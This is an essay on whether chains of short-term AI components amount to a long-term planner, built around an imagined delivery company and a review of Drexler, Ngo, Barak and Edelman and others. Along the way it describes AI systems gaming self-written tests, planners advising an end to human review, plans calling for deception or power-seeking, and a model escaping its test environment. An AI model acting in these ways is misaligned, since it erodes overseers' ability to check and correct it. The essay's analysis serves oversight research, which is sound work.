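# Do short-term AI components working together amount to a long-term planner, and what does that mean for oversight?

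## The question, the two options and the basic terms

Many AI products now combine several AI components. Each does a limited job, such as predicting a quantity, drafting options or carrying out a single step, and passes its result along. Researchers who study advanced AI disagree about whether components like these, none of which plans far ahead, amount to a long-term planner when they together run something that lasts for years. Some hold that people still set the long-term direction and the AI only supplies pieces of the work. Others hold that the components can jointly do the job of a long-term planner, even though nobody set out to build one. This matters for oversight because a board or regulator has to know where a strategy comes from before it can check or change it.

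An imaginary delivery company illustrates the disagreement. One AI component forecasts next week's parcel volumes for each district. Another proposes a few plans for the week, covering which depots get more vans, which prices to change and which premises to rent. A third scores each plan on the results it predicts by the following Sunday. Several more carry out the steps, booking drivers, writing to landlords and updating the price list. All the components write to a shared record. Every Monday a human director receives the top-scoring plan and signs it.

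No component takes account of anything that happens after the week ends. Yet two years of the shared record show the company repeating the same pattern eleven times. It enters a town next to one it already serves, keeps prices low there until it has most of the local trade, raises them, and moves on to the next town. This looks like a fairly good expansion strategy, but no document in the record states it, and the director never wrote it down either. The question is who made it.

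### The dilemma

The puzzle fits into a short argument:

1. A strategy sustained over years needs something that selects among long-term courses of action.
2. Either people make that selection, or AI parts do.
3. So either a person is a real decision-maker, or the combined system is the planner.

A *real decision-maker* is a person whose own judgement would change the strategy if it differed from the AI's proposal. The *combined system* is all the AI components, shared records and any people involved, working towards one outcome. The *planner* is whatever part, or combination of parts, produces the long-term course of action. The director therefore belongs to the combined system under either answer, and the question is whether her judgement changes the company's strategy.

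The move from "AI parts" to "the combined system" depends on the fact that no single component in the delivery company is a *long-term planning agent*, meaning a system that selects among courses of action by their expected effect on a goal far in the future. If the scoring component ranked plans by the company's likely position in five years, it would be such an agent, and that would easily explain the expansion. Since no component does this, if the AI side made the selection, the parts must have made it jointly.

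If the director is a real decision-maker, oversight mostly means protecting and checking her judgement. She needs sound information, time to read it and the power to refuse, and others can hold her to account for what she signs. If the combined system is the planner, inspecting the components one at a time will probably miss the strategy, and someone has to be able to watch and stop the whole system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that take actions, describes a central monitor that enforces overall budgets, conflict checks and stop conditions. But the monitor is meant to prevent redundant tool calls and exhausted resources, which are much easier to spot than an unwanted strategy.

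The company as a whole might choose the strategy, rather than the people or AI components within it, or nobody might choose it at all. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on philosophical theories of group agency to suggest that a collective such as a fully automated corporation may have motives and representations of the world distinct from those of its members. If so, a list of the company's human and AI members could leave out the agent that chose the strategy.

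### Where the question comes from

The debate goes back to a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a broad range of *AI services*. These systems would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and people would still choose among the strategies they suggested. In *Comments on CAIS* (short for "comprehensive AI services"), Ngo (2019) objected that a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice no longer has a function. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, defended the human role. They imagined a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and doubted that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage. *Distributional AGI Safety*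 (2025) sets out a "patchwork" hypothesis, on which general intelligence could emerge from a network of specialised agents with complementary skills. Its example is a financial analysis report that may be beyond any single agent in the network.

### The parts of a combined system

A *short-term component* is an AI part that receives a bounded task and that its developers or users judge only on the result of that task. Every AI in the delivery company is one. Barak and Edelman give a useful test for the human equivalents, which is whether the work can be judged on its own merits. Software or a bridge design can be, but nobody can assess a company's or a country's strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

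The bridge has to stay up for decades, but they classify it as a short-term task because engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. So a task can have lasting effects and still count as short-term, provided that a quick and trustworthy test exists. The delivery company's rental contracts are a harder case. The director can check on Monday whether the rent is fair, but she may not find out for a year or more whether the company ought to be in that town.

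An *evaluator* is the part that scores options, including by their later consequences. The delivery company's evaluator doesn't count anything after Sunday, but a programmer could easily add a term for customer loyalty or for the value of a depot next spring. Each such term would move a little of the long-term choice into the scoring. The evaluator is therefore a good place for an auditor to start when checking whether one component has begun to set the strategy without anyone noticing.

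An *executor* carries out one step of a plan made elsewhere. The component that writes to landlords needs an address, a budget and perhaps a tone of voice. It doesn't need to be told why the company wants a depot in that town, and a reviewer who read only its letters would learn very little about the expansion.

An *orchestrator* splits a task, assigns the pieces and joins the results. In the delivery company, the orchestrator is a plain script that runs the forecast, the proposals and the scoring in the same order each week, then hands out the steps of the signed plan. But an orchestrator can be much more capable than a script. Drexler counts coordinating other service providers as itself a service. Ngo suspects that a component that allocates other services on a large scale would need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. An episode is the stretch of activity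 over which a system pursues one task, so such an orchestrator would hardly be a short-term component. Drexler and Ngo disagree, among other things, about whether a system can always break coordination into bounded pieces and still compete with one that doesn't.

The delivery company's layout resembles one that Drexler sketched for engineering design. In his version, the system generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against objectives and constraints, and stores useful results in a shared library for later projects. He stresses that design work normally serves goals that are bounded in space, time and value. The delivery company runs the same loop, but its work has no natural end. Each Monday's plan starts from the depots, customers and prices left by earlier plans, and this continuity seems to matter more to the example than the power of any one component.

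*Approval* means a person's formal consent to a proposal, whether or not it reflects independent judgement. The director has given it about a hundred times over two years, but that alone doesn't show whether she decides the company's direction. She might have compared every plan with her own idea of where the company should go and been ready to refuse one that led elsewhere, which would make her a real decision-maker even if she never sent a plan back. Or she might have changed details every week, such as a driver's shift or a price, and left the direction exactly as the system proposed it. An outside observer would probably mistake the second case for the one in which she is in charge, because she makes more changes.

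She also receives a plan for only one week at a time, so she is never asked to accept or reject the expansion as a whole. She can judge the overall strategy only if she puts the weekly plans together herself or asks someone to do it for her.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

The *horizon* of an objective, plan or choice is how far into the future it takes consequences into account. In *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023) define the planning horizon as how far ahead an agent looks when it decides what to do. A myopic planner considers one step, a finite-horizon planner considers a fixed number of steps, and an indefinite-horizon planner considers however many it takes to reach the goal. An infinite-horizon planner has no end point. They add that the modules of one system may have different horizons. Their example is a delivery robot that plans its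 work over a fixed number of hours, treats bringing someone coffee as a job of unknown length, and keeps its balance for as long as it runs.

People call an AI system "short-term" or "long-term" based on any of three different lengths of time: the horizon of the objective developers used to train it, the horizon of the plan it produces, or how long it runs. The last is not strictly a horizon, because a system can run for years without taking any later consequence into account.

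Barak and Edelman separate the training objective from the goals that a system appears to follow once it is in use. Their standard case is next-token prediction, in which developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text. They accept that a model trained in this way may go on to make decisions over a long period. (Developers now often add a stage of training that rewards success on whole tasks, which stretches the objective well past a single fragment.)

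If the delivery company's proposing component is a plain next-token language model and the director asks it for a five-year plan, it will write one in about a minute.

| | Horizon of the training objective | Horizon of what it puts out | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting component | One week of parcel volumes | One week | Two years, without a break |
| Proposing component, on a normal Monday | The next fragment of text | One week | A few minutes |
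| Proposing component, asked for a five-year plan | The next fragment of text | Five years | About a minute |
| Combined system | None: nobody trained the parts together | One week on paper, with a two-year pattern in the record | Two years |

Even if the five-year plan is a poor one, it shows that a component trained on a short-term objective can produce a long-term plan. The delivery company therefore cannot conclude from how its components were trained that none of them could do so. Nor can it conclude that a component plans far ahead because it has been running for a long time. The forecasting component has worked continuously for two years and still takes no account of the week after next. Running indefinitely and planning far ahead are closely linked even in Poole and Mackworth's textbook, which classes a legged robot's stabilising module as an infinite-horizon planner because it must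 never stop, although each correction it makes could well depend only on the next moment or two.

Who made the strategy depends on whether effects years away influenced the choice of plan anywhere in the combined system, including the director. This standard is stricter than Barak and Edelman's definition of a goal, under which an agent has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve that goal. By their definition, the delivery company, treated as a single agent, very plausibly has the goal of regional expansion, whoever or whatever supplied it. But the same record of expansion could have come about in two ways. Something in the system may have preferred each town because of where it would lead. Or neighbouring towns may have been the cheapest to serve each week because the vans were already nearby, and the weekly choices happened to add up to regional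 expansion.

One sign of long-term planning would be a week in which the system accepted a worse result for the sake of a later gain. The low prices in each new town aren't necessarily an example, though they look like one. If the evaluator awards points for new customers, low prices can earn the highest score that week, in which case the system has given nothing up.

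## The view that people using short-term AI remain the strategists

Those who think people will stay in charge of strategy claim that a firm could give a person a real deciding role, use short-term AI for almost everything else, and lose little to a rival that left strategy to a machine. Barak and Edelman argue for this from the limits of long-range planning, and Drexler from the way engineers can divide planning into bounded jobs that end with a person's choice. The claim doesn't require that the delivery company's director be in charge of strategy, and she may well be signing plans that she doesn't direct.

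### Why long-term AI would have to be much better

Barak and Edelman argue against what they call the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own and overpower humanity. They assume that AI will one day far outperform today's humans in many fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone will build AI that can devise strategies lasting years.

Proponents of this view judge an AI's goals in hindsight, from its behaviour. Experts often can't say why AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, makes a particular move, but by the end of the game they can often see what the move was for. A goal counts as long-term if it needs planning comparable to a plot to take over the world in duration, complexity and the number of other agents involved. By this standard, winning a chess game and picking the shares that will return most next week are short-term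 goals, while maximising a company's market value over a decade or a country's GDP over a generation is long-term. Short-term AI can still take actions, such as driving a car or trading shares.

Barak and Edelman argue that the scenario needs two hypotheses to be true:

- **Loss-of-Control Hypothesis 1:** there will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
- **Loss-of-Control Hypothesis 2:** an AI will need long-term goals in order to be powerful in several key domains.

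Hypothesis 1 isn't enough for the scenario, because even a hostile long-term AI far more capable than any human would face people who have short-term AI to harden computer systems, detect misinformation and monitor other AIs. If those tools are about as strong as the long-term AI in the fields that matter, it has no decisive advantage. The scenario therefore also requires AI without long-term goals to be much less useful, which Barak and Edelman doubt.

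The imaginary contest between firms follows the same reasoning. If Hypothesis 2 is false, the firm with a human chief executive can have nearly everything its all-AI rival has except the AI chief executive. The outcome then depends on how much difference an AI makes in that one job.

Even if training long-term systems gives the best results, Barak and Edelman think developers may be able to extract the useful parts without the long-term goals. They note that some components of AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess program with many hand-designed features, which then beat programs of AlphaZero's type. This shows that useful parts can move between systems, but it is weak evidence about strategy because both programs have only short-term goals by the essay's own definition.

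Chess also provides some evidence against this view, which the paper mentions in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Human leaders could likewise stop adding anything to their firms. The argument that they will remain useful depends on business being much less predictable than chess.

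### Advisers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman's "AI Advisor" model is one of two ways they describe in which AI might help run a company. The AI simulates the effects of possible decisions and may suggest some, while people decide and judge the results. The AI must explain how a decision would improve some measure that people understand. Their example is selling a product at a loss to gain market share.

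In the "AI CEO" model, the AI chooses a whole long-term strategy. The steps don't each make measurable progress, the strategy's merits can't be explained briefly, and it works only if the company keeps to it. In this model, the strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that is correct because every reply has a counter-reply, and so on through an enormous tree of moves. The people in charge would have to follow the AI's recommendations blindly.

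Suppose the delivery company's proposing component recommends a depot that will lose money for eighteen months. If it were an adviser, it would have to give a reason that the director could question, such as the share of local trade the firm would hold by the end, whereas if it were the chief executive, it would present the depot as one move in a plan that nobody could understand. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would accept this, given how much people disagree even about whether a human chief executive is good. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman business intuition, but they see no evidence for one in the successes of deep learning. They also think a great executive's gut feeling is often less about particular decisions than about which measures matter most, such as market share over short-term profit.

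They also point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, yet undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. A director might likewise be able to judge a plan she could not have devised.

This seems less helpful for strategy than for physics. By Barak and Edelman's own test, strategy is work that nobody can judge with confidence in advance, so the director may have no quick way to check a plan. She can learn the plan's purpose from an explanation about market share, but not whether the plan will work. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the AI wouldn't know either.

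The delivery company falls between the two models. Each Monday's plan comes with a score on a simple measure, as an adviser's plan should, and no one has to trust an argument too long to follow. But the director hasn't chosen the expansion, and a system can explain each decision well without explaining the overall strategy.

### Why skill might matter less further ahead

Barak and Edelman mainly argue that superior analysis helps less as the time horizon grows. Sophisticated models easily beat simple rules, such as predicting the average for the season, at short range, but their errors gradually increase with distance until they do no better than those rules. In weather forecasting, heavy computation is most useful over days to weeks, and economic forecasting seems to follow a similar pattern. They cite forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to spend effort on questions that are neither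 so regular that a rule of thumb will do nor so unpredictable that nothing helps.

Proponents of this view expect the results of a company's strategy over many years to be mostly unpredictable, because they depend on many people who react to one another. A brilliant AI chief executive would then be like a brilliant meteorologist asked whether it will rain on a particular day next spring. Critics reply that a planner can do well without detailed predictions by building up money and technology that are useful in most futures.

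Barak and Edelman look for the same effect in human careers. They reproduce Swedish men's average scores on the army's entrance exams, from Dal Bó and colleagues, along with annual earnings. The table gives most of these figures.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
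| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that politicians and chief executives make longer-term decisions than doctors and lawyers do, yet score lower on cognitive tests. The heads of the largest firms earn three times as much as doctors but average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, roughly three standard deviations above the mean.

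But the table shows who gets the job, not what helps people do it well. If boards choose people for their experience, contacts or nerve, the average score can be moderate even though higher scores would improve results. In the chief executives' rows, scores rise with firm size, as does pay, which suggests that higher scores do help. Economists have also found that some chief executives consistently do better than others on many measures of company performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can be much good at long-term decisions.

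Barak and Edelman reply that companies already pay chief executives a great deal, so if cleverer ones would do better, it would be odd for companies in general to have missed the chance to hire them. They also doubt that a talent for leadership is as measurable or transferable as a talent for chess. Steve Jobs had very different results at Apple and at NeXT, and people still disagree about the record of Jack Welch, who ran General Electric. So an individual executive may matter a lot for reasons that have little to do with processing information. This is a fair reply, but it weakens the table as evidence, because we can then learn little from the scores about what makes a chief executive good.

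The division of jobs by horizon is also questionable. A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists can follow very long programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many companies care mainly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. If so, the table may not compare long horizons with short ones.

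The larger problem is that differences among humans are weak evidence about systems far beyond the human range. The averages in the table all lie within one standard deviation of each other. An AI that could read every customer's messages and simulate thousands of responses by competitors would have a much larger advantage than a director with a slightly higher test score. Barak and Edelman can reply that extra ability of any kind stops helping past a certain horizon, but that repeats the weather argument, and the Swedish figures add very little to it. The argument most needs to establish how soon a company's prospects become unpredictable, and neither the weather nor the test scores show this.

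### Can short-term training produce long-term goals?

Even a director who makes all the strategic decisions could lose control if her short-term AI tools had long-term goals. Barak and Edelman think this is unlikely. They argue that training on a short-term objective will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the goal is causally linked to that objective, or at least has a lasting correlation with it.

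Barak and Edelman illustrate this with an AI software developer. In training, it receives a set of tests as its specification, writes a program, and earns a reward if the program passes. In use, it also writes the tests that will check its later work. It could therefore write a faulty test, accept a poor result on that task, and collect easy rewards on the tasks that follow. They call this worry unfounded, because the training maximises the reward on each task separately, not the total over a series of tasks that the system has shaped for itself.

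GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained on next-token prediction and released in 2020, is a real example of short-term AI. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few would score badly because nothing in the earlier text makes them likely, but after ten or so, another "blah" would be very easy to predict. A system that maximised its total score over a long text might write this way, since the later gains could outweigh the early losses, but GPT-3 doesn't.

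Barak and Edelman accept that short-term training could produce a long-term goal by accident, for subtle reasons. They think avoiding such accidents should be easier than giving good values to an AI that developers deliberately built to care about the distant future. They add that the loss-of-control scenario requires the accident to happen in every powerful system in the key domains and to produce much the same goal each time.

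Their argument treats a trained system as maximising the objective it was trained on. Drexler shares their optimism but rejects this picture. He describes the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as part of the training method, not something the finished system seeks. If he is right, good results on short tasks show how a system behaves on those tasks, but not what other tendencies it has. A system with a long-term goal might even do well on the tasks in order to avoid correction.

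The essay's account of training is also out of date. In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and that the most exciting advances had come from other methods. They gave a mathematical reason to expect the difficulty to last. If a task takes H steps and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. With p at 5 per cent, a system finishes a ten-step task about 60 per cent of the time but a hundred-step task only about 0.6 per cent of the time, which leaves it almost no successes to learn from.

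But the same formula shows that developers could get around the problem by making dead ends rarer. A model that hits a dead end only once in a thousand steps would finish a hundred-step task about 90 per cent of the time. Developers now start with capable language models and use reinforcement learning to reward them for completing multi-step jobs, often in software environments that can be reset as easily as a chess game. Barak and Edelman's account of reinforcement learning is therefore out of date.

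They also assumed that AI systems would learn little on the job compared with what they learn in training. They estimated that a worker takes in about two million tokens, or word fragments, a year. They compared this with roughly a trillion tokens in a future AI's training, which they equated to five million years of a worker's reading, though their own figures give half a million. The gap is enormous either way, but a combined system can accumulate information without retraining any of its components. The delivery company's shared record carries one week's results into the next, and anything that reads the record can use them.

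Even with these changes, developers can't train directly on ten-year strategies, because they can't run a company for a decade, score the result and repeat the process a million times from the same starting point. Many of the longer jobs that developers now reward, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, are still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because someone can judge the result immediately. The example of the self-written tests is more fragile because it depends on developers scoring each task separately. Rewarding the total over a series of linked tasks would remove that protection.

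### Planning as a bounded service

Drexler's argument allows for superintelligent planners, as long as planning remains a bounded service that stops once it has delivered its result. Many researchers worry that a capable AI would try to preserve itself and gather resources, since doing so helps with almost any long-term goal. Drexler replies that it doesn't help with a task that ends soon. A translation system, however intelligent, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and any effort it put into other things would be waste that developers have good reason to remove.

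People often worry that a large collection of such services would behave like a single agent, but Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". The case usually starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways must choose as if maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called a utility function. Drexler points out that a component can meet these conditions trivially, for instance by acting only once. So even if a component is rational in this sense, we can infer very little about what it would do over a longer period.

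A group of rational parts also need not be rational as a whole. For a simple example from voting theory, suppose the delivery company had three evaluators and chose its next town by majority vote. The first ranks the towns Ashby, Barton, Corley; the second Barton, Corley, Ashby; and the third Corley, Ashby, Barton. Two of the three prefer Ashby to Barton, two prefer Barton to Corley, and two prefer Corley to Ashby. Each evaluator is consistent, but no utility function could produce the majority's choices. Drexler also notes that a client can put a question to one service and then to its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

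This refutes the claim that rational parts must add up to one rational agent. They could still add up to a planner, which requires much less. Human boards presumably have circular preferences too, and some of them keep to a strategy for decades. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a system that acts as a single agent, and he considers the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour a real concern.

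He could describe a pattern like the delivery company's expansion as a "tropism", a tendency that a large system shows because of many local incentives, without any agent planning it. The world economy acquires resources and improves its technology in this way. He argues that treating such a tendency as a will is like attributing a will to an ecosystem. If the company's expansion is a tropism, then no AI planned it, but the director didn't plan it either, so this defence doesn't show that she is the strategist.

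Drexler also expects people to be able to see what a system of services is doing, even if they can't see inside its components. They can control what information each component receives, which limits what it can pass on, and watch what passes between components. They can also monitor which services a component uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so if it began to use one for synthesising neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning.

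The delivery company has given up part of this protection. Drexler would keep performing a task separate from accumulating experience, but the company's components all write to the same record. If the components were general language models, they would also start with a lot of knowledge. A letter-writing component would already have a concept of regional expansion, even if nobody had told it why the company wants a depot.

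### Who chooses among the plans

Drexler leaves strategic choices to people because he thinks they lose little by making these choices themselves. A missile defence or a high-frequency trading system may have to act faster than any human can, but in strategy quality matters more than speed. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy provides for a very rapid response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options just as well. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

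He would have the AI offer several plans with different costs, benefits and risks, without deciding how to weigh them. A person could then contribute by choosing between the plans even if she could never improve any of them, which partly answers Ngo's objection that such a chief executive has no function. One plan might bring faster growth and another might protect more jobs. The choice depends on what the owners and the director want, and better forecasting can't settle that. The delivery company's director sees only the top-scoring plan, so she never makes this kind of choice.

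Drexler says a decision-maker under time pressure could scan the menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". That might not make her a real decision-maker. If every option leads in the same direction, her choice changes only the details, and whatever drew up the menu has set the strategy.

The AI might also push her towards one of the options. Drexler proposes that developers prevent this through how they define success. If a plan is worth 10 when the client follows it and nothing when she refuses, and there is a 50 per cent chance that she follows it, the expected result is 5. A system that developers optimise for results could play down the risks, raising the chance to 90 per cent and the expected result to 9 without improving the plan. If developers instead optimise the system for the plan's value assuming the client accepts it, overselling the plan would not raise its score.

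But Drexler warns that competition for customers may favour advice that appeals to people over advice that serves them. He thinks a superintelligent adviser could be very good at manipulating people. Barak and Edelman are more sceptical, and remark that being smarter than a dog is of limited use in getting a bone away from it. Drexler's view seems the safer one to assume when designing oversight.

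Planning as a service has a more basic problem. In an online discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. The service might finish within its limits and still produce a plan that causes human extinction or deceives anybody who might object. A person who reads the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry could skip that review and pass the plan straight to other machines.

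Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the report, replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan, not the service. He thought this made them easier to find and fix, since people can inspect a plan and ask for one based on a sensible interpretation of the request. He admitted he couldn't really say why the situation felt easier to deal with.

The exchange shows that Drexler's definition limits a system's results, resources and working time, but not how far ahead it plans. A service that spends one hour on a twenty-year plan meets all three limits, but if it picks that plan for its effects in twenty years, it is a long-term planning agent for that hour. Drexler's safeguards then depend heavily on the person who reads the plan.

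### Open agencies and the arrival of language models

Drexler wrote his report just before large language models became prominent, and he later adapted the idea to them. His "open agency model" divides a large undertaking, such as building a factory or developing a drug, into separate roles. People supply the goals as prompts. Generative models propose a variety of plans, most of which go unused. Different critics help select among them, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules. Independent monitoring then guides revisions to the plan.

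Drexler wants planners to write their plans out instead of keeping them inside one opaque system. The components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, so people have a fair chance of reading it too, and they can reject any plan that is poorly explained. In separate work on "role architectures", he argues that language models can readily play the different roles.

The delivery company already has some of these roles: a proposer, an evaluator and several executors. It lacks the variety of critics, and nothing monitors the company's direction over the years. Adding both would be fairly inexpensive. A critic that read the full record once a quarter and described the pattern in plain words could let the director accept or refuse the strategy as a whole.

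The open agency model also changes what makes a component short-term. In his 2019 report, Drexler suggested that optimising a system for one task would remove abilities the task didn't need. In the open agency model, he stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large and extremely capable models could fill any or all of the roles. A component that writes letters might also be able to run the company. It counts as short-term because of the job people have given it, so its limits depend on how well the arrangements around it keep it to that job.

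In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler reviewed his report section by section and found that its general model still fitted well, but he made some significant concessions. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He now thought that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut this argument, and that general agent-like systems might be easier to achieve than he had supposed. He still saw no persuasive argument that powerful single agents would be more valuable or safer than well-organised services, but he expected people to build them anyway.

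The update skips the chapter on strategic decisions, so it leaves his 2019 argument about senior decision-makers unchanged. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* describes his recent work as still pushing back against the habit of thinking about AI in terms of agents. It also lists when people might want agents among the questions he hasn't explored enough.

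## The view that the combined system becomes the strategist

Most people who doubt that humans will stay in charge of strategy accept that bounded AI services will come first. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo expects such services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. A service might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding the law as a lawyer does. Ngo also thinks a superintelligent system made of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent. But he doubts that the arrangement would last or be as unlike an agent as Drexler expects.

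### Joining the services together

Ngo sums up his objections as a trade-off. Weaker services are easier to make safe than powerful ones, but harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Much of his argument is about combining them. He says many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he often revised it. He can't see how several services could jointly understand such ideas, or how a service that did understand them would work with another that wrote essays.

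Ngo accepts modular AI in general but objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. Systems that learn their own internal arrangements already tend to outperform systems that people design by hand. If nobody has to understand the modules, he points out, we could call each lobe of the brain a "service", and the whole would be as unsafe as any other agent. He adds that services needing similar abilities would probably be more efficient as one system.

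Shah similarly predicted that integrated systems will gradually replace modular ones as computing power and data grow. Drexler told him by email that integrated agents only seem simpler because people picture them as a box and forget the mechanism inside. Shah also thought that an opaque, integrated system might still specialise in bounded tasks and never search for long-term plans, so Ngo could be right about integration but wrong that it will produce a long-term planner.

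Services could also merge gradually. A commenter on Shah's summary described a language service that supplies several others, such as a translator and a spelling corrector, and learns from the errors they send back. Shah broadly agreed that such halfway systems were possible, and expected the language service's internal representations to become harder for people to interpret. The delivery company would partly merge its forecasting, proposing and scoring components if it trained them together on yearly profit. They would keep their separate jobs but share a training objective with a one-year horizon, and the messages between them might no longer mean what the director thinks.

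Recent work offers some support to both sides. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how organisations combine their members' skills, cites OpenAI researchers who have run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems and find it hard to make them coordinate, because training easily settles into a state where each agent works alone. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a system that divides tasks among specialised agents can do better than a single model trained to do everything.

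If Liao and colleagues are right, Ngo is too pessimistic about combining weaker parts. But their system needs an orchestrator that can divide unfamiliar tasks well, and this component, which Ngo calls an overseer, worries him most. It would have to understand the world broadly, and it would probably need long episodes. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the other services to pursue that goal. The limits on each service would then give little protection, because together the services could do most complex tasks.

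Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The two would then disagree mainly about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one. The delivery company could divide its overseer into one service that allocates each week's jobs, another that adjusts the budgets each month, and a third that revises the instructions of the other two each year. All three would have bounded tasks, but the company could still ask the yearly service to choose the instructions that would leave the company strongest in five years. Dividing the overseer may make it easier to check, but it doesn't shorten the overseer's planning horizon.

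Ngo's simpler point is that a firm could become more efficient by removing a chief executive who adds nothing to its AIs' strategy or to how they carry it out. The narrow AIs would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners might well give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

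This scenario shows how a firm could end up with a long-term planner through a series of ordinary decisions. The delivery company's board might notice that the director never changes a plan's direction and stop asking her to sign. A year later, someone might replace the evaluator's weekly score with an estimate of the firm's future value. Because people supply the long-term goal, the scenario doesn't show that short-term components can become a planner on their own.

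### A bounded service with a dangerous plan

Wei Dai's question about the plan to cure cancer came out of a disagreement over how hard it would be to turn services into a dangerous agent. Dai thought it might be easy, because someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans and give the pair internet access.

Shah replied that Drexler wouldn't call this the kind of agent people fear, because nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one goal, and its goal would depend on the user's request. He again said that any harmful subgoals would be "one level up", in the plan, which people could test against a model of what humans approve of. An opaque agent might have no separate plan to inspect. He also thought the harmful subgoals would appear only if the user told the planning service to maximise an outcome.

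Drexler had argued that bounded tasks end too soon for deception or power-seeking to help, but Shah concedes that a service with such a task could still write a plan that calls for both. Executors with equally short tasks could then carry it out. If nobody reads the plan critically, the combined system has chosen a long-term course of action and is following it, even though no component has a lasting goal of its own. The remaining defence is that a written plan is easier to correct than a hidden goal, which helps only if people check the plan and correct it.

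It also requires a plan to read, and the delivery company has none for its expansion. A careful reader of any one weekly plan would find nothing to correct.

Peter McCluskey, another participant in the discussion, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task for software and would want people to break it down. After rereading the report, he concluded that Drexler would let senior decision-makers use a service that could do broad strategic planning, and that they would probably restrict access to it. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations develop such services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI. McCluskey found the assumption plausible but thought it was one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

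*Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect that even an honest planning service would push towards less human control. The service has to find the best plan that its owner's resources allow, and it is one of those resources, so the best plan may give it more to do. For example, the delivery company's planner might recommend that the director stop reviewing plans on Mondays because the delay loses business, and this could be good advice by the measure she gave it.

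In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that the ability to act also makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem will often learn more than one that processes whatever people give it. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool that only answers questions.

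Gwern also points out that advice can have much the same effect as action when enough people follow it. A navigation app only suggests routes, but thousands of drivers take them, and routes that suit each driver can make traffic worse for everyone. The drivers and the app form a combined system that changes a city's traffic, but nobody chose the resulting jams, so this is a better example of Drexler's "tropism" than of a planner.

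Barak has replied that he never claimed agents would be useless or that people would have to approve everything. He expects most of an AI's intelligence to come from training a large model on fixed data, with a small amount of further training to make it useful. For models like GPT-3.5, he estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation went into training on fixed data. Developers have since put much more effort into training models to act, so that figure is a poor guide to current systems. Even if it still held, a small amount of further training could direct a large model's intelligence towards a distant goal.

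*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a version of the argument for general readers. It claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that developers also want agents because their customers do. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. This example shows that a model can take surprising initiative within a task, but not that it has goals for what happens after the task ends.

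### From short-term training to long-term goals

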